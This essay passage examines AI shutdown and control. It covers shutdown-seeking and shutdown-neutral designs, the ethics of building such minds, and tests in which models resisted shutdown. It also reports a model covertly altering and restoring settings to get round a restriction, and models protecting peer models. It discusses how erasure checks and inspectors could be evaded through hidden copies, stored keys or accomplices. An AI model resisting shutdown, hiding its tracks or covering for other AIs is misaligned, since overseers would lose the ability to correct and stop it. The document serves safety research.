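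Helpers that make paperclips could plausibly share the goal of being switched off, but a guard could not, because it would have a reason to stop guarding. If the system wants something to keep it off for a thousand years, it needs a successor that will stay on that long and resist anyone who interferes, which is the kind of AI that people feared to begin with.

Salib, a law professor, offers a more general reason to expect few successors in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). Salib argues that an AI should fear a more capable AI for the same reasons that people should. In his example, a paperclip AI builds a stronger system to collect steel, and the new system starts dismantling the hardware that the paperclip AI runs on. Giving the new system the same goal may not help, because the two would still compete if the goal counts only the paperclips that each AI makes itself.

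Training a successor is no safer. An AI that has learned to value bending metal into paperclips might train a successor on the same rewards, and the successor might find that casting them is faster and come to value casting instead. Neither AI could easily read the other's goals, because training spreads them across billions of numbers. Salib expects an AI to understand this danger before it can improve itself, and to gain that ability before it knows how to keep the result loyal, so he thinks it would probably wait.

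Salib's argument gives much less reason to expect restraint from a system that wants to be switched off. His paperclip AI fears a successor that will destroy it, but a shutdown-seeking system would welcome one. Two systems that both want to be off also have no reason to fight over steel. The departing system would need to worry only about a successor keeping it running or switching it on again, not about what else the successor did to the world.

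The makers could widen the goal so that the system succeeds only when everything it has built is off too. The system could then no longer succeed while leaving guards running, but it would be closer to the system that tries to switch off everything resembling itself. A narrow goal lets the system leave something dangerous behind, while a wide one requires it to decide what counts as its own work and may lead it to destroy too much. A workable goal has to fall between the two, and nobody has written one down precisely.

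### Training that teaches a different goal

All of these arguments assume that the makers can give the system the goal they chose. Goldstein and Robinson concede that a system rewarded for pressing a button may come to care about the button instead of being off, and they suggest that negative rewards like those in AIXI might avoid this. They also name two failures that their proposal doesn't address. A dangerous system could behave well only during testing, or a system's desires could change, as people's sometimes do.

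Training adds another problem, because the system could never practise permanent shutdown. Its makers would have to switch it on again each time it reached the button, perhaps thousands of times. It might learn to want the button press followed by another task, or only the press itself.

Conitzer describes a different failure in systems that take their goals from written instructions. If earlier training has taught such a system to complete every objective it receives, and its instructions list shutdown first and a useful task second, it might delay shutdown until it had completed the task as well as possible. It could make major changes to the world in the meantime.

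Conitzer recommends combining the goal of being shut down with other safety methods, so that if the system doesn't acquire that goal, it still has a harmless second one. A system that works only to be shut down lacks this protection. It doesn't care about people and does their tasks only so that they will switch it off. If training gave it some other goal instead, its makers would have an ordinary unaligned superintelligence, designed on the assumption that it wanted to be shut down.

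### An agent that doesn't mind when it stops

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) wants something less extreme, an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that this is hard. Agents that satisfy some harmless-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press, even when they have to give something up to do so. This is because an agent that is indifferent between a short life and a long one will prefer whichever gets slightly better.

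In 2025 he proposed solving the problem by giving up the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Many people can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still can't choose when the mint has chocolate chips, although they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Similarly, his agent has preferences between outcomes in which it stops at the same time, but none between outcomes in which it stops at different times, however good or bad they are.

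He then argues that a competent agent of this kind would never give up anything to change its chances of stopping early or late. One of his examples is an agent that cares only about paperclips.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It allows shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| It resists | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. The neutral agent ignores the probabilities and compares the columns. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip whenever it stops, so it allows the shutdown. To train such an agent, he would lower its reward when it keeps choosing lives of the same length, so that it learns to choose between different lengths at random. He and his colleagues have tried this on simple agents with good results.

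A neutral agent can be reckless because it ignores the chance of early shutdown. Suppose it wants its user to have as much money as possible. It can work, which earns $1 now with a 1% risk of early shutdown, or steal, which brings in $2 now with a 99% risk. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100 in either case. Working brings in $100 on average and stealing only $3, but stealing gives $1 more whether the agent stops early or late, so the agent steals. For an assistant, a good remedy is to shut it down, which it doesn't resist, and teach it that stealing is bad. But a system that acted recklessly while destroying the world's most dangerous laboratories might do damage that retraining couldn't repair.

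Unlike a shutdown-seeking system, a neutral agent has no reason to threaten people, cause destruction or rush its work in order to get switched off. But it also has no reason to withdraw. After its one major act it would wait for instructions, like any task-directed system, and its operators would decide when to switch it off, whereas a shutdown-seeking system would remind them of their promise to do so.

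The successors a neutral agent might build are an unsolved problem. If it simply copied itself, the copies would also be neutral. To make one that resisted shutdown, it would have to change the copy without ruining its abilities, which would probably mean solving an alignment problem of its own. It also wouldn't spend extra resources on hiding the work, so people would have a fair chance of noticing. But the agent might sometimes gain by building a robot in advance that would resist shutdown on its behalf if some later piece of news was good, though the resources needed to build the robot should usually deter it. The proposal makes dangerous successors less likely but doesn't make the agent prefer safe ones, and Thornley accepts that it would be hard to ensure such a preference.

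### Whether it is wrong to build such a mind

If a superintelligence has interests of its own, its makers would affect those interests by making it want to end. Martin and colleagues begin their paper with a line from David Hume's essay on suicide, saying that age, sickness or misfortune can make life "worse even than annihilation". If their negative rewards are taken literally, an agent receiving them would be in this condition at every moment.

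An agent that prefers to be switched off need not be suffering. Suppose one agent receives a reward of 0.6 at each of ten steps while it is on, and counts each step spent off as worth 1. Staying on is then worth 6 in total, and being off is worth 10. A second agent receives −0.4 per step while on and counts being off as 0, so its totals are −4 and 0. Both agents value being off by 4 more than staying on, so they make the same choices. The first could be contented and looking forward to something better, while the second could be in constant misery. Their makers couldn't tell from the choices alone which one they had built, or whether either felt anything.

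In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious probe, with as strong a claim to moral concern as a human being, whose designers have made it want to die on a scientific mission to the Sun. They think designing it this way would be wrong, even though the probe goes gladly. They also think an AI with that moral status should have a proper sense of its own worth and be free to question the values its makers gave it.

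A defender could reply that the probe gets what it wants, and that every AI gets its first goals from its makers. But parents also shape what their children want, and few people would excuse parents who raised a child to want to die for their research. The child's eagerness would make it worse, because it would show how fully the parents had succeeded.

Schwitzgebel and Garza's remedy conflicts with the purpose of the design. A superintelligence that is free to question its values might decide to stay, and nobody could then make it leave. Its makers would have to choose between respecting it as a possible person and being confident that it would go.

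Making a system work for its own shutdown also raises a moral problem. Its makers create a mind that wants to stop existing, keep it running against its wishes, and shut it down only after it has done what they want. The longer waits and slow shutdowns meant to discourage cheating would be punishments. Restarting the system for a second job would break the makers' promise after the system had done its part. Keeping the promise would mean deleting every copy, and then nobody could repair the system's mistakes. An agent that is neutral about being shut down avoids most of these problems because its makers don't give it a wish to die, but they have still taught a mind not to care how long it lives.

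Yudkowsky would prefer to avoid the question by building a superintelligence that is not a person. In *Nonsentient Optimizers* (2008), he argued that a process could be extremely good at steering the world without being a person. If he is right, its makers could give it any attitude to its own end without wronging anyone. But they would need to know what makes something a person, and there is no accepted test. If they wrongly decided that it was not a person, deleting it would kill someone who was willing to die only because they had made it that way, and keeping it on would force someone who wanted to die to go on living.

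## Whether anyone could know that it had really gone

The people who let a superintelligence act need some reason to believe that it will stop, and later that it has stopped, however it feels about its own end. A short argument seems to show that a promise to leave could never give them that reason.

### Why the promise seems to add nothing

The argument goes like this:

1. The aims of a superintelligence are either sound or unsound.
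2. If they are sound, it has no need to leave, because it would go on doing people good.
3. If they are unsound, it will not leave, because it can pursue almost any aim better while it is running.
4. A promise to leave is therefore either unnecessary or false.

This argument assumes that a system with sound aims will keep them, but its aims may drift. Suppose the chance of serious drift is 0.5% a year. A system that leaves after one year then has a 99.5% chance of having had sound aims throughout, and one that leaves after 200 years has only a 37% chance. A system with sound aims could do this calculation and would have good reason to leave while it could still rely on its own judgement. Its promise would be useful because it would bind the less reliable system it might become.

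Whether an AI is sound enough to trust also depends on the job. People trust a locksmith to open a door without wanting him to run the household. Similarly, a friendly AI with slightly wrong goals could be safe for a week and still need to leave. This argument assumes that a bounded job is easier to get right than open-ended rule, an assumption Christiano doubted in his exchange with Yudkowsky.

People may also want control over a ruler who governs well, for the reasons Pettit gives. A system with sound aims would take that wish seriously and leave because of it. Thornley makes the related point that any AI agent that always did what people wanted would always shut down when they wanted it to.

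The claim that an unsound system will stay is also weaker than it looks. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that a system may have many goals. Staying on may help with one and conflict with another, such as respecting people's preferences, so nobody can predict what the system will do without knowing all its goals and how it weighs them. He also describes asking his dog to drop something it has picked up on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. A system could similarly prefer to stay on and still go when someone tells it to. A system whose only goal is to be switched off would also leave, even if it didn't care about people at all.

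So the argument fails as a proof, but a practical difficulty remains. A trustworthy system and an untrustworthy one would make the same promise, and Thornley thinks it will be hard to tell whether an agent is fully aligned unless researchers get much better at understanding what goes on inside models. Suppose people think a system is as likely to leave as promised as it is to pretend. If 90% of pretenders could stage a convincing departure, then seeing one would raise the chance that the system had really gone from 50% to about 53%. If checks let only 10% of pretenders through, it would rise to 91%.

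Good checks would be more useful than any promise to leave, because if people could confirm that the system had gone, they would have to trust its aims only while it was running.

### What present models do when asked to stop

Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers have interrupted today's AI models in the middle of a task to see whether they stop. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems on a simulated computer, where the model ran a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, the model saw a notice that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. If it still answered later problems, the researchers counted it as resisting. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

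Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that it should do so even if this interrupted its work lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and telling it that this instruction had priority over every other lowered the rate to 2%. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting AI agents, the study covered more than 100,000 runs, and some models resisted in up to 97% of them despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. The gap between 97% and 72% presumably comes from different versions of the instruction.

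Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought that unclear instructions explained most of the result. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only saved its work first. The model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs with no instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the prompt told it to allow one. They then made it clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, and explained how to let it happen. Compliance rose to 100%, and stayed there when they told the model that a newer one would replace it. The same wording worked on o3 and o4-mini. In another version, they asked for shutdown only after the model had handed in its answers, and all three models complied every time.

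BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a one-week project that reproduced Palisade's result and then, using DeepMind's wording, got o4-mini to comply in all 100 runs. With no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and with none in 1,000 runs it could be about 0.3%.

Critics of DeepMind's explanation accept the numbers but think the model works out that being off would stop it from finishing, and acts on that, as theory predicts. In their view, a firm instruction outweighs this reasoning without removing it, and longer and harder tasks may strengthen the reasoning. The DeepMind side replies that this would still be good news, because developers could write the limits they want in plain language and put them above every task. The two sides disagree about whether instructions will still outweigh this reasoning as models become more capable,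 which a test on maths problems can't settle.

The newest results suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran the maths test on the latest version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model interfered with its shutdown in 39% of runs when only warned of it, and in 2% when told to allow it. Fangcun added that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

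In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tried to make the test more like real work. They took recordings of AI agents repairing software or doing jobs on a command line, and of human developers working with an AI. They cut each recording off partway, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to continue. The request had six wordings, from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the budget was nearly spent. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature showing whether the request came from its real operator. Seven models, 150 tasks, six wordings and ten stopping points made 63,000 tests.

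The models failed to stop in 0.8% of the software repairs, 3.6% of the command-line jobs and 1.4% of the developers' sessions. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line jobs. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models' stated reason was that the task came first. Kimi K3 treated the budget warning as a reason to finish quickly. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to stop more often near the end of a software repair (6.1%) than at the beginning (1.6%). A separate model classified the stated reasons, which may not be the real causes.

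Biyani and colleagues also ran the tests without any signature, and hid fake stop requests in files that the models read as they worked. A model should ignore these fakes. The results for the command-line jobs were:

| Model | Did not stop for a real request (signature available) | Did not stop for a real request (no signature) | Obeyed a fake request (no signature) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
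| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Without a signature, the models that stopped most readily for their operators also tended to stop for impostors. Neyman's watchman has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it has to resist everyone who tries to switch it off except those who follow the agreed procedure. The signature helped most models a great deal, but it proves only that someone holds the right key, so it can't show that a president signed freely.

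Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophes from Palisade's study. Nothing harmful was at stake in the maths test, it was a single task, one model accounted for most of the failures once the instructions were clear, and DeepMind's wording eliminated the rest. The later tests address some of these objections, since they cover more tasks and newer models, and a few failures remain. But none of them involves a system that would do great damage by carrying on.

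For a machine meant to act once and leave, the most useful finding is that unfinished work seems to explain most of the resistance to being stopped. The three models in DeepMind's test stopped without resisting once they had handed in their answers. This is encouraging if the job has a clear end, but less so if it never seems quite finished.

The tests are much weaker evidence of whether a superintelligence would keep its word. A trustworthy one would pass, but so would an untrustworthy one that wanted to stay, because it would recognise a test more reliably than today's models do. A failure would be valuable evidence, but a pass would be only about as informative as a convincing departure, which 90% of pretenders can stage.

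### Proving that a memory is empty

Cryptographers have a method for showing that a small device has forgotten everything, and it doesn't require anyone to trust the device. In 2010, Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, were thinking about cheap sensors of the kind that help to run water and power networks. If a virus has infected a sensor, there is no point in asking the sensor whether it is clean. Perito and Tsudik therefore don't look for the virus at all. They leave it nowhere to be:

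1. The checker produces as many random bits as the device's memory can hold.
2. It sends them to the device, which writes them over everything in its memory.
3. The device reads its memory back to the checker, bit by bit.
4. If every bit matches, nothing that was there before can have survived.

Suppose the device secretly keeps back 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary text. It then has 20 bits too little space to store what the checker sent, so it has to guess the missing bits. Each guess is right half the time, so the chance of getting all 20 right is 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Keeping back 30 bits would lower this to about one in a billion.

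Compressing the data wouldn't help. If the memory holds n bits and the device keeps back b of them, the rest can be in at most 2^(n − b) different states. The device gives one answer for each state, so it can be right for at most 2^(n − b) of the 2^n strings the checker might have sent, which is again 1 in 2^b. This holds for any device, provided the bits are truly random. If the checker sent the digits of pi, the device could store a short program to calculate them and use the rest of its memory for something else.

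Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also describe a version in which the device returns only a short answer, a kind of checksum calculated from all the data and a secret key. The key is the last part of the random data, at least 128 bits long. Because it arrives last, the device can't calculate the checksum as the data comes in and throw the data away, as it could with an ordinary checksum that needs no key. This version relies on the checksum being hard to forge, an assumption the slow version doesn't need.

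An even faster version checks only a random sample of the memory. In Perito and Tsudik's example, a device with 5,120 blocks of memory hides something in 51 of them, about 1%, and the checker tests 512 blocks. They put the chance of catching it at 99.94%, but their formula gives about 99.4%, so roughly one attempt in 170 would go undetected.

A superintelligence is presumably much too large to hide in 20 bits, so a rough check might be enough to rule out the system itself. If it needed at least 1% of a machine's storage, a sample of 2,000 blocks would miss it about twice in a billion attempts. But a sample could easily miss 32 bytes, which is enough to hold the key to an encrypted copy somewhere else. The full check would find those bytes too, but it would take a long time. Perito and Tsudik needed about a minute to send random data to a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory. A data centre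 with an exabyte of storage (a billion gigabytes) would take 93 days to fill over a link that carried a terabit per second.

The checker also has to know exactly how much memory the device has. A sensor with a secret second chip as large as its official one would pass every time, and Perito and Tsudik note that no software test can rule out altered hardware. The device must also have no contact with anyone else during the test, or it could send the random data to an accomplice and retrieve it later. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming its radio. Later designs time the replies instead. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reply that arrives within a microsecond can't have come from an accomplice more than 150 metres away. These conditions are reasonable for a sensor on a laboratory bench, but not for a superintelligence that has spent a week inside other people's computers.

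Perito and Tsudik also leave open how the device can verify that the checker is genuine. If anyone could pose as the checker, an aggressor could erase Neyman's watchman just before an invasion and have mathematical proof that the erasure had worked.

Certified deletion is another approach, based on quantum physics. Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, and measuring it generally disturbs it. A sender can therefore encode a message in quantum particles so that the receiver can either read it later with a key or measure the particles in a way that destroys it. The sender checks the results of the destructive measurement against a secret record. If they are right, the receiver can no longer recover the message, even after learning the key. This is stronger than filling up a memory because it rules out a copy made earlier. But it works only for information that was in quantum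 form from the start and that nobody has yet read. Today's AI models consist of ordinary numbers, which a computer has to read to run them, and anything that can read them can copy them.

### Copies, helpers and plans

Checkers who find an erased machine know only that one copy of the system is gone. Another copy could be stored on a pocket-sized drive, since a trained model made of a trillion two-byte numbers takes up two terabytes. If a departing system has hidden 100 copies and the checkers have an independent 99% chance of finding each one, there is a 63% chance that they miss at least one.

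But a stored copy does nothing until somebody runs it, and running a very large model takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors like those Scher and colleagues want for their treaty could watch for that without knowing where the copies were. If the system's one act was to destroy the world's AI chips, its copies would also have nothing to run on, unless it had kept some chips for them.

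Copies are at least the same thing as the original, but a machine may also build other machines, hire contractors and set up companies. Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, a talk on how to build a machine that doesn't mind stopping, thinks that getting it to stop is reasonably manageable and that saying what has to stop is harder. People have a rough idea that a person ends at the skin, but a machine's makers could switch it off and find what he calls "an army of its minions and hired help" still at work on the original job. A system that fears interruption has a special reason to spread its work around this way, because an attack on its headquarters would then do less damage.

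Tyler would have the machine shut down its helpers too, as in the wider version of the shutdown goal, and tell its contractors to stop. Before the final switch-off, he would put it through a quiet period in which it scores only by doing none of its former work. This would give it a reason to call off everyone still working for it, and people could watch for anything that carried on. The quiet period would expose helpers that need regular orders, but not one instructed to wait twenty years.

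Influence can also last without any helpers. Suppose a caretaker spends its last year founding a hundred excellent universities, writing their statutes and choosing their first professors. The checkers then find every memory empty and no copy anywhere, but the caretaker may still have decided what several generations will believe. Human founders also shape what later generations believe, but they are much less able to predict the result. As with the $250 in Yudkowsky's example, nobody could tell by looking at the universities whether the machine had chosen them to bring about a particular outcome.

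The makers might limit this by having the system list every change in advance and treating any unlisted change as a violation. They could understand a short list, such as "these forty buildings will lose power on Tuesday". But a system able to predict politics decades ahead could choose the forty buildings for the political effects, and the makers could not tell this from the list.

Tyler describes a dilemma about whether the system should care what happens after it has gone. If it does, it has a reason to arrange the future through helpers and contractors, and so in effect to go on working. If it doesn't, it has a reason to push problems past the date it leaves. A machine that gives no weight to anything after 2100 has no reason to prevent waste from leaking in 2101. He compares this to a theory of ageing, on which harmful genes persist because they act late in life. The AI Nanny is more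 likely to put off problems in this way than Neyman's watchman. The Nanny would know when its 200 years ran out, and it could keep food cheap until then by exhausting the soil. The watchman leaves when the major powers agree, so it would have no fixed date to plan around, although it could probably guess how the talks were going.

The work a system leaves behind could also lead people to restart it. Conitzer considers keeping an AI in a sealed computer, shutting it down, and only then reading the scientific answers it has written. He warns that the AI might write them so as to trick people into starting it again without the seal. People might also bring it back without being tricked. Tyler expects them to be reluctant to switch off anything so useful, and they would look for a copy afterwards for the same reason.

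### Checkers who know less than the system

An inspection at the end also works only if nobody has removed the evidence first. *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes some of Fangcun's tests in which the DeepSeek model temporarily changed settings on its computer to get round a restriction, then restored them. Someone who checked only after the task might have found nothing wrong. Reliable checks would have to run the whole time, on equipment that the system can't reach.

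A superintelligence would have a large advantage in any check that relies on judgement, such as questioning it, reading its reports or studying its plans, because people would be matching their intelligence against its own. Its advantage is much smaller when the check relies on physical quantities, because it can't store more than its memory holds or run a large computer without using electricity and giving off heat. Perito and Tsudik's slow version is the clearest example. It works even against a device with unlimited computing power, so long as the device has no extra memory and no outside help. The system's intelligence would be useful only for breaking those conditions, by hiding a chip or bribing a guard, so the makers have to make sure those conditions hold.

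That is a strong reason to agree on the checks before switching the system on. Until then it can't influence the people designing the checks. They can build the computer so that a check is possible, with a memory of known size, an erasing program that nothing can overwrite and a single outside line that someone can cut. They can also rehearse on weaker systems, stopping them often and inspecting them each time, as Tyler recommends. Before anybody depends on the machine, they can decide who will order the shutdown. Conitzer worries that people may misjudge when an AI should stop, or may know that it should but be tempted to keep the benefits a little longer. A rule written in advance would help with both problems, if people kept to it.

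Conitzer's design, in which any dangerous ability would also let an AI reach its off switch, could give an early warning too, but only under strict conditions. Developers must test an AI that can only just reach the switch before they build anything stronger, the AI must press the switch at once, and the developers must then stop. If all of this holds, nobody ever builds a dangerous AI. Conitzer presents the proof to show how much has to go right. It would fail if ability jumped suddenly between two models, or if a developer carried on after the warning.

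Other AIs could also do the checking, and they could read far more than any human inspector, but they might not be impartial. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found that every model tested would act to protect another model without being asked. An AI inspector might therefore report that a system had gone when it had not. The makers could use several inspectors from rival developers, or simple programs that only compare random numbers. The simple programs seem safer wherever the check allows them.

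All these precautions work best on a system that never leaves its building, but one that sabotages the world's laboratories has to run on thousands of machines belonging to other people. After that, nobody knows how much memory it has had or whom it has been in contact with, and proof that the original computer was erased doesn't show that the other machines have been. The makers could instead keep the system sealed and let it send out only designs, which people then build and use themselves. They could erase that system and be almost certain that it had gone. But they would still have to understand its designs well enough to know that none of them did anything extra, and every rival project would keep running while they studied them.
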